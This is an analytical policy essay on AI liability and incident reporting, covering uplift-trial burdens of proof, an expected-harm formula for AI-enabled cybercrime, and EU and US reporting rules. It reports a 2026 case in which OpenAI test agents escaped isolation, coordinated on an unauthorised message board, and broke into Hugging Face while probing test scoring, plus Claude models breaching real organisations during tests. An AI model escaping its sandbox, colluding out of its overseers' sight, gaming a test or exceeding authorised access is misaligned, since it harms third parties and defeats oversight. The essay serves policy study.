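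Some judges have refused to treat the rule as fixed. New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1992 that a doubling of risk was one piece of evidence among others. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld full damages for the estate of a woman who had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, although her exposure at work had raised her risk by only 18%. That increase implies a 15% probability that the exposure caused her cancer. English law makes this exception because science cannot establish which exposure caused a given mesothelioma. Victims of an AI-assisted attack could make a similar argument if nobody can establish what the attackers would have done without the model.

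### The nuclear workers' scheme

Congress went much further for people who developed cancer after working on American nuclear weapons. Under the compensation scheme it created in 2000, government scientists estimate each worker's radiation dose, and a computer program applies the same formula as above. Both the dose and its effect are uncertain, so the program calculates a range of possible percentages. Under federal regulations (42 CFR Part 81), officials then use the 99th percentile, the figure that only 1% of the range exceeds. If that is 50% or more, the worker receives a fixed payment of $150,000 and medical care. A worker whose most likely figure is 15% can therefore qualify if the range is wide enough.

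The laboratory trial would easily pass this test. Its credible interval ends at the 97.5th percentile, and the 99th percentile would be a ratio of about 3, which converts to a probability of causation of roughly 66%. Under the doubling rule, the same trial yields a probability of 29%, so the claimant would recover nothing.

The scheme compensates many people whose cancer had other causes. Congress accepted this because the government had exposed the workers and often kept poor records of their doses, so it would have been unfair to make them bear the uncertainty. An AI developer is in a comparable position, since it can run trials and keep logs and victims cannot. But the payments to nuclear workers are modest and come from public funds. A developer would have a much stronger objection if it had to pay for 200 deaths, or withdraw its main product, based on a 99th percentile estimate.

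The rule also makes poor evidence more valuable to claimants than good evidence. If two models had the same central estimate, the one with the smaller trial would have a wider range and so be more likely to meet the 50% line. Applying the rule against developers would at least give them a reason to pay for larger trials.

### The same trial under different burdens

A regulator trying to restrict the models in the laboratory trial would have to choose its claim carefully. The table uses the estimate for a typical task. The 86% is a rounded figure from Hong and colleagues. The other probabilities are approximations that assume the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

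| Claim about the models | Probability that it is true | Could a regulator show it is more likely than not? | Could a developer exclude it with 95% confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They raised success at all | 86% | Yes | No |
| They more than doubled it | About 13% | No | No |
| They raised it more than 2.8 times | Below 2% | No | Yes |

Neither side can prove its case about doubling, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show a doubling, the models stay on sale. If the developers must rule one out, the models need stricter safeguards or can't be released.

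The result depends on the standard of proof and the amount of uplift required, as well as on who bears the burden. A developer that had to show only that a doubling was less likely than not would win, because the probability that uplift fell short of a doubling is about 87%. Placing the burden on the developer changes the outcome here because the developer must meet a 95% standard. The regulator would win under the ordinary civil standard if the agreement required only some uplift. Drafters who write "uplift" without a number therefore leave the most important decision, how much uplift to require, to whoever applies the text.

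### Deciding without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These apply to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company acted because it was not sure it could rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

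Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached that conclusion from its tests. Anthropic's own thresholds for the planning trial do not explain it. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it close enough to the 2.8 threshold that it was "unable to rule out ASL-3". No model could have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4 times.

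The other evidence was mixed. Experts who questioned the model noted substantially increased risk in parts of the weapon acquisition process, and it scored 0.83 on a long virology task, above the 0.80 threshold for concern. However, it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, where the threshold was 27. A regulator with the burden of proof could not have restricted the model on this evidence.

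OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies took on the burden of proof themselves, and they could decide how much proof it required. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 relies less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In 2025, doubt about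 whether a model had crossed a lower threshold had been enough to trigger protections. If an agreement relied on companies' own precaution, the companies could change how much doubt triggers protections.

### What each rule costs

If regulators must prove uplift, possible victims bear the risk while the evidence is uncertain. Regulators would also depend on the companies for evidence, because a proper trial needs a version of the model without safeguards, which usually only the developer can supply. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. A requirement to prove uplift would make a model harder to restrict if its developer ran no trials, or only small ones. Results also arrive late. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, by which time developers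 had released successors to the models it tested.

Requiring developers to rule out uplift also burdens people with harmless questions. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested safeguards for biology assistants and found that they exceeded the study's 20% limit on interference with benign requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made Fable 5 hand over to an older model. These restrictions may not stop attackers either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the people with AI models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, though the models dated from the first half of 2025.

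Zhang and colleagues nevertheless want developers and governments to bear the burden of either showing that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adding much stronger guardrails. That is a reasonable default for a danger that could kill thousands, provided that developers can meet it. A trial could show that a capable model does not double a novice's chance of success, but no trial could show that it gives no help at all.

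An agreement could therefore name a ratio that developers must rule out before relaxing their safeguards, and leave the burden of proof with the claimant when a tribunal awards compensation. The ratio would be a political choice, because Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk and judged the available evidence too thin to support one. If the ratio were 2 and the central estimate stayed the same, a laboratory trial would need about 470 participants, rather than 153, for its 95% interval to exclude a doubling. It would need more if the effect varied widely between tasks. At 39 four-hour sessions each, 470 participants would spend about 73,000 hours in the trial. Few small developers could pay for that, so the members might have to fund such trials jointly. They would also have to decide how long a result remains valid and whether it covers the next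 version of the model.

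## Additional expected harm: a proposed threshold worked through for cyberattacks

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 100 times a year and succeed 2% of the time. An AI model then reduces the effort so much that they try 300 times a year, with the same success rate. A trial like those in biology would find no uplift, because researchers assign the task to every participant and so don't measure whether the model leads to more attempts. But the expected number of successes has risen from 2 to 6 a year. If the 200 extra attempts would not have happened without the model, it accounts for 4 of the 6 expected successes, a probability of causation of 67%.

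AI may well affect cybercrime in this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, attributes past limits on the number of attacks mainly to a shortage of skilled labour, which AI is now easing.

The method that Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 estimates how much harm a model adds in a year across all attacks, counting extra attempts as well as more successful ones. Nobody has to establish whether the model caused a particular attack.

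### The formula

For each attack route, such as fake emails that trick people into revealing passwords, expected harm is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. Anterola and colleagues add up all routes with AI, subtract the same sum without it, and scale the result by how openly the developer releases the model:

added harm = s × Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

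N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it, and Σ sums over all routes. The release multiplier s is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. If each success in the opening example costs $1 million, the model adds $4 million a year in expected harm (300 × 0.02 × $1 million − 100 × 0.02 × $1 million). An uplift trial measures only the change in P, which is zero in this example.

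### The $500 billion baseline

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose another $200 billion, including repair costs, and defences cost about $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues use this total as their estimate for a world without AI, although some of the data come from a 2025 survey, when criminals already had chatbots.

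The business figure comes from a British survey that asked firms what their worst incident of the year cost. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled it to allow for other incidents, an adjustment they call a subjective judgement, and scaled it up to the world economy. The individual figure comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans on six kinds of cybercrime. The calculation assumes that those six kinds make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but the same report gives a share of 14% for 2024. At 14%, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion and the whole baseline about $740 billion.

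### What one model adds

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, assuming that anyone could use it. They divided the $500 billion among ten attack routes, choosing figures that added up to that total. On one route, criminals break into a large company's network, lock its files and demand a ransom. The baseline is 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success, or $100 billion. They assumed that the model would lead to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these would succeed, adding 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

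The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 tries. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the other success rates, the numbers of extra attempts and the division into routes are their own assumptions.

Even the 60% is doubtful. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, using figures from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) for ransomware against smaller firms. They got 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using 8.4% would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion.

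| Attack routes | Harm per success | Harm added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Password theft and common malicious software | $10,000 to $20,000 | $26.4 billion |
| Impersonation fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $250,000 to $550,000 | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $4 million | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or through suppliers | $50 million to $500 million | $0.24 billion |
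| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $3 billion to $10 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $67.9 billion |

Most of the total comes from the increase in attempts. If the extra attempts succeeded only as often as existing ones, they would still add about $59 billion.

The calculation omits two large effects that work in opposite directions. It assumes that AI does not help criminals who were already active, although the formula allows for such help. If their attempts on the six cheapest routes succeeded at the same improved rates, the total would rise to about $164 billion. The calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If AI prevented half the added harm on the four cheapest routes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

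On these assumptions, a model that failed every simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. The dollar figure therefore depends more on guesses about ordinary fraud than on the ability of the model being tested.

### How release changes the total

The same model adds different amounts of harm depending on who can use it. The range in the last column reflects the uncertainty in the $500 billion baseline.

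| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Harm added per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| Same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
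| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

For vetted customers, the multiplier is higher on routes that need more skill, because identity checks keep out most amateurs but a hostile state can pose as a legitimate customer. To bring the harm from public access below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. Because the baseline is uncertain, that figure could be between 0.7% and 7%.

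No measurements support these multipliers. Anterola and colleagues present them as targets for auditors, who would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors and how often users bypass the filters. The multiplier of 2 for open weights also covers only one year. A developer can shut down its servers after that, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

Expert opinion gives only a rough guide. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters about worms, malicious software that spreads by itself between computers. The median respondent expected less damage if developers kept a dangerous model on their own servers with safeguards, or gave defenders a four-month head start before publishing it. But respondents disagreed widely about how much less, and the survey had only 17 to 21 participants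 per round.

### Many small crimes and one catastrophe

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. They acknowledge that this figure applies to a single incident and use it only as an order-of-magnitude reference. A model that adds more than $1 billion a year in expected harm does not necessarily meet SB 53's definition, because most of that total comes from small crimes.

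The mismatch is more serious for an agreement meant to cover only catastrophes. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that a 0.2% rise in cybercrime would add $1 billion in harm a year. An agreement with that threshold could cover any popular chatbot that helped criminals write more convincing emails.

Negotiators could instead count only attacks that are catastrophic by themselves. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, the average successful attack causes more than $1 billion in harm only on the last two routes, which together add about $10 million a year. The model's additional expected harm would then fall from 68 times the threshold to one hundredth of it. The $10 million estimate is probably too low, because a few supplier attacks would far exceed their $500 million average, and because Anterola and colleagues assumed that the model gave little help with the most sophisticated attacks.

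Halstead and Righetti began with large events and got a much higher figure. In their scenario, an open-weight model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop the powerful exploits, or break-in tools, that such worms need. They estimate that such a model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. In this scenario, respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Starting with large events better suits an agreement limited to catastrophes, but there are few past cases to check the estimates against. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the two best-known worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion. Power grids have no comparable case, and GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic grid attack as about 10,000 times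 more disruptive than any on record.

### What members would gain, and what they would argue about

An agreement based on expected harm would give its members a common unit for comparing developers in different countries, who word their thresholds differently. It would also let a government act before an attack.

But members could dispute every input. A government that chose the lowest baseline, the 8.4% success rate and strong AI defences on the cheap routes would estimate about $5.5 billion in additional expected harm from public access to the same model. One that chose the highest baseline and counted help to existing criminals would estimate about $330 billion. Both figures exceed the $1 billion threshold, so the dispute would matter less for public release than for vetted access, where the result is much closer to the threshold.

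Researchers can check some inputs separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the harm from ten ransomware gangs as 10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × a 6.4% success rate × $0.8 million, or $102 million. The same figures imply revenue of about $210,000 a year per gang member, which the researchers judged plausible after comparing it with Russian salaries. Checking AI's contribution after the fact is harder. Lukosiute and colleagues consider global damage totals too uncertain to show it, and suggest having a standing panel look for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware.

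The lowest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for stronger safeguards is a rate of completing the simulated attack that is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed amount of computing. They do not base the trigger on the dollar figure. The April 2026 releases show why a common trigger might help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 tries, and OpenAI added safeguards under its own cyber threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic was still cautious and, according to Halstead and Righetti, had not publicly released a version without strong cyber safeguards.

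To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the method they chose, however, a single success meets this requirement, so whether a model meets the trigger depends heavily on the number of tries. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of 10 tries, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 50. Negotiators would have to fix the number of tries, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

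### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues would measure biological harm in casualties, but they assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack. Police records and insurance claims give some idea of how often cyberattacks occur and what they cost. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that none of the three terms can be checked against experience. Experts can estimate the terms, but no later data would correct a wrong estimate.

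The simulated network attack also has no biological equivalent. Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, while obtaining materials, stabilising an agent and spreading it are largely physical problems. Anterola and colleagues outline a future threshold, which a model would cross if experts estimated that it had, for example, doubled the chance of a successful attack, mainly by helping with those physical stages. In their formula, though, doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance. The physical stages matter more because their chances of success have more room to rise. If a novice already has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly, AI can at most double it, whereas a 1% chance of spreading the agent could rise a hundredfold.

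### The test events

In the assisted attack, the model raises a group's chance of success by 3 percentage points, so each group that would have tried anyway adds 0.03 × 200, or 6 expected deaths. A group that tries only because of the model adds 10. If the members set a threshold of 50 extra deaths a year, the model would cross it once nine groups that would have tried anyway used it in a year. The weaker model, which would fail the "more likely than not" test after an attack, would cross it with 32 such groups a year. Nobody knows how many such groups exist, and one successful attack would not reveal the number. A tribunal awarding compensation for those 200 deaths would still need a causal test.

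Each of the three interchangeable models also adds 6 expected deaths per existing group, because each is compared with a world without AI. No developer could therefore escape the agreement by arguing that the other models were available. But adding the three figures would give 18 deaths per group when the real increase is 6, so they could not be used to divide compensation.

The formula does not fit the unsupervised agent well, because Anterola and colleagues designed it for attacks by people. Regulators could replace attempts with the number of agents in use. If companies ran 10 million agents a year and each had a one in 10 million chance of causing $1.5 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $1.5 billion. At one in a billion, it would be $15 million. No test could reliably distinguish chances that small, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the lack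 of historical data as an obstacle to measuring loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes harms that arise from interactions between agents and cannot be traced to any one of them. For these harms, an annual total would have an advantage over a causal test, because regulators could include the losses without identifying which agent was responsible, provided they could estimate how often such losses occur.

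## Reporting an incident before its cause is proved: the EU rule and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In the first days after a disaster, nobody can apply a causal test or check an estimate of annual harm. But governments need to know quickly that an AI system may be involved, because logs disappear and the same model may be causing damage elsewhere. Incident-reporting laws therefore require a weaker link between a system and a harm than liability laws do.

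### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The loosest causal wording now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
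- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the definition, which does not mention attackers. The word "indirectly" suggests that a death would still count if it resulted from a killer's own decision.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or border control, to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the first report may be incomplete.

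The Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission considers an indirect link between an AI system and the harm sufficient and gives the example of an AI system's incorrect medical analysis. In such a case, the harm would usually come through a doctor's decision based on that analysis.

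Neither text gives a percentage for "reasonable likelihood". The 60% probability of causation in the assisted attack would surely be enough. The weaker model's 29% might be too, since a chance of nearly one in three is a good reason to investigate. Victims could then lose a lawsuit over an incident that the provider had to report.

Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have this duty. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But the definition already matters because Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

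### Who investigates

The Commission's draft guidance does not cover the Article 55 duty. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused to sign. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other listed harms. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company does not need proof that the model caused the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the duty covers disruption that a model is "reasonably suspected" to have caused.

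The company must then investigate itself. It has to send the authorities information that includes the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It must also send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

It makes sense to ask the company because it has the logs. According to the code, evidence is often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone notices an incident, so companies must set up record-keeping in advance. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay reporting until it was certain.

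But a company that investigates its own incident has an interest in the result. The Commission's AI Office has been able to check the company's findings since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over these providers began. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

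Some companies may prefer to report too much. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing by OpenAI that the AI Act may not have required. A few unnecessary reports do little harm, but if every provider sent one for each death in which a chatbot might have played some part, the AI Office could miss an important one.

### American triggers

American legislators have limited reporting by restricting which events count, not by requiring a stronger causal link. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only above the law's size thresholds.

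Deception is the only category of reportable incident in SB 53 that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to report any unauthorised access to their models' weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

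| Rule | What must have happened | Certainty required | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Death or injury after stolen weights or loss of control; harm of catastrophic size; or deception of the developer | The harm must result from the model or the theft, except for deception | 15 days |
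| FRONTIER Act | Stolen weights or loss of control, with or without harm; otherwise as SB 53 | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred | 72 hours |

The bill would cut the deadline to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report would go to a law enforcement agency. The public could also submit reports. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

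The bill does not define "loss of control", and the term's meaning matters much more without the injury condition. A narrow reading would cover only agents that resist being stopped, while a broad one would cover any agent that does something its developer did not want, including the agent that deletes its customers' data to save space. The question rarely arises under SB 53 because somebody must first have been injured.

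### When the developer sees the help but not the harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether such triggers would catch the events they are meant to. They designed a sequence of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules for epidemics, banking and nuclear accidents. They applied the criteria to ten documented cases to see whether they would have raised the alarm, at which step, and on what evidence. They also changed details of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

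Five cases warranted international coordination, including a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China had used Anthropic's Claude. Two warranted a lesser alert, and three did not meet the criteria. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few and that other assessors might judge them differently. The team was also testing criteria it had designed itself. Its conclusions about the EU and California come from comparing their laws, as they stood in April 2026, with the findings from the cases.

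The most relevant gap appears in cases like the assisted attack. A developer may see its model help someone with a chemical weapon, but any deaths occur outside its systems, and the police who find the dead may never see the conversation. If the law requires confirmed harm before a report is due, the developer has nothing to report, and the people who could confirm the harm don't know to ask the developer. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see most of the early warnings but have the least incentive to pass them on.

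They propose reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its result. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Their list for immediate escalation includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control.

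The second condition would exclude the assisted attack. Comparable groups using the model fail 95 times in 100, so the deaths are not highly probable, even though the expected toll is 10 people. A better condition would weigh probability and severity together. The smallpox rule in effect does this, since most single cases of a disease never become an epidemic.

One of the discarded cases shows another weakness. Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody confirmed that AI had played any part. The first of the eight criteria is that AI was a causal factor, so the case failed there and never reached the list for immediate escalation. That may have been the right result, but testing for causation first excludes cases in which the developer's logs would show whether AI was a cause. A treaty could let a government that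 has found a plot ask developers abroad whether the suspects used their models, before anyone decides whether AI was a cause.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise laws that treat each incident separately. European banking rules require firms to count together computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule in an AI agreement would cover the 40 small poisonings that might escape SB 53's single-incident requirement, if investigators could show they had a common cause.

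### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

On 26 August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

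Like other early accounts, Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), published two weeks before the reports, said the breach came from a model "hunting for test answers". METR reached the slightly different conclusion that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answer key. Either way, they were trying to do well on a test that people had given them, and no person had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

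The attack would not have happened without the agents, so the causal link meets the but-for test and the "directly or indirectly leads to" standard, and it would satisfy almost any other wording. It is harder to decide whether the result was a harm that each rule covers.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the incident was reportable under EU rules but that future ones may not be. The incident fits the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches well. It fits the Act's own list less clearly, because a break-in is not necessarily serious harm to property. Taylor Wessing says that depends on factors such as economic impact and whether the damage is permanent.

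A future incident might fall outside the reporting rule if it happens before a model's release, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing at that stage unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it had planned an isolated laboratory test, and a regulator could answer that the test stopped being one when the agents reached another company's systems. The regulator's view seems better, since otherwise planning to isolate a test would excuse a developer from reporting even a serious failure of that isolation. Companies that signed the code may have to report anyway, because it covers risks during development.

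Under SB 53, the break-in probably did not have to be reported as a loss of control, because nobody is known to have been killed or injured. It could be argued that it had to be reported as deception, because agents that coordinate on an unauthorised message board may be evading their developer's monitoring, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

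If the FRONTIER Act had been law, it would probably have required a report for loss of control. The report would have been due 72 hours after OpenAI had facts supporting a reasonable belief that control had been lost. If OpenAI had those facts on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, about a month before its public account. The treaty phrases about assistance would not apply here, just as they would not apply to the unsupervised agent.

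### Who was the cause

Nobody intended the attack, but many people made decisions that led to it. OpenAI chose the task and the scoring, ran 1,200 agents at once and relied on barriers that failed. Hacking is a foreseeable result of testing agents for hacking ability, and on Hilbert's view foreseeability is enough to hold people responsible. Hugging Face's own defences also failed, but that shouldn't affect the liability of whoever is responsible for these agents, just as a burglar's liability doesn't depend on the quality of the lock.

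Causation is difficult to establish only for individual agents. The attack would probably have succeeded without any one of the 700, so no single agent passes the but-for test. About 500 agents did not join, although some may have helped through what they posted. The difficulty does not affect OpenAI, which ran them all. If the agents had come from three developers, each could have said that the other two companies' agents were enough for the attack to succeed, as the owners of the interchangeable models do. An agreement would need a rule for combined conduct like the one mentioned in *Burrage*, and logs from all three companies to apply it.

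Other companies had similar failures. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. Members of an agreement might dismiss each event as too small if they considered it alone, but together the events suggest a common weakness in how companies isolate their most capable agents. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to look for this sort of pattern.

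### If the damage had passed $1 billion

A larger loss would not have changed which agents broke in or why, but several laws would have treated the event differently.

SB 53 would have covered the break-in as harm from a catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's delay in recognising its own agents would be strong evidence that such oversight was missing. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in, but SB 53 would not have required it to compensate Hugging Face. If a state had enacted the ARCH Act, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation, and OpenAI could not have used the agents' autonomy as a defence.

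The parties would then have argued about the size of the loss. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count damage to intangible property, but if the agents had copied software worth $2 billion and deleted nothing, Hugging Face would have lost only the software's secrecy. Repair costs are easier to prove but would rarely reach $1 billion. A judge could treat lost secrecy as damage to property, though neither text provides a method for valuing it.

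The size of the loss could also take months to establish, so a developer required to report only losses above $1 billion would have to wait or guess. Under that rule, the government would never receive a report of an event like the one in July, even though the next group of agents might reach a hospital network or a bank. A catastrophe-only agreement needs a reporting threshold based on the harm an incident could have caused, even if it keeps the higher threshold for compensation.

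### The US-China channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not published a definition of one. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the US proposed a notification system in September 2026 for incidents that could threaten national security. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the American account quoted in War on the Rocks (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The passage that the article quotes from the Chinese account mentions dialogue and preventing misuse, but not a channel.

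On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA (2026), the channel was not yet operational in mid-November, and senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly.

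Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. By late November neither government had announced that the incident channel was working or published a trigger for using it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

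War on the Rocks compares the arrangement with Cold War measures such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which had value without inspections or penalties. The two countries later set up centres for exchanging warnings and in 2013 extended their role to cyber incidents. The hotline shows that rivals can use a channel with no precise trigger, because a leader can decide when to call, though this also leaves a leader free not to call.

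AI negotiators could adapt the notification rule in a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, agreed after the Chernobyl disaster. A state must notify others of an accident that has released or is likely to release radioactive material, if the release "has resulted or may result" in contamination across borders that could matter for another state's safety. The state need not know why the reactor failed or prove that anyone is ill. An AI version could require notice when a government has reason to believe that a model under its jurisdiction may have contributed, or may soon contribute, to mass harm abroad.

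### The test events as questions of notification

Suppose the chemical weapon group in the assisted attack is in one country and the model's developer is in another. If the developer notices the conversations before the attack, the EU code, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not require it to report them, because nobody has been harmed and it has not lost control of the model. The trigger adapted from the nuclear convention would require the developer's government to warn the group's country. After the attack, police would have the suspects but would need the conversations from the developer. A reasonable suspicion that the group used the model should be enough for a request and a reply, even if the probability of causation later turns out to be 29%.

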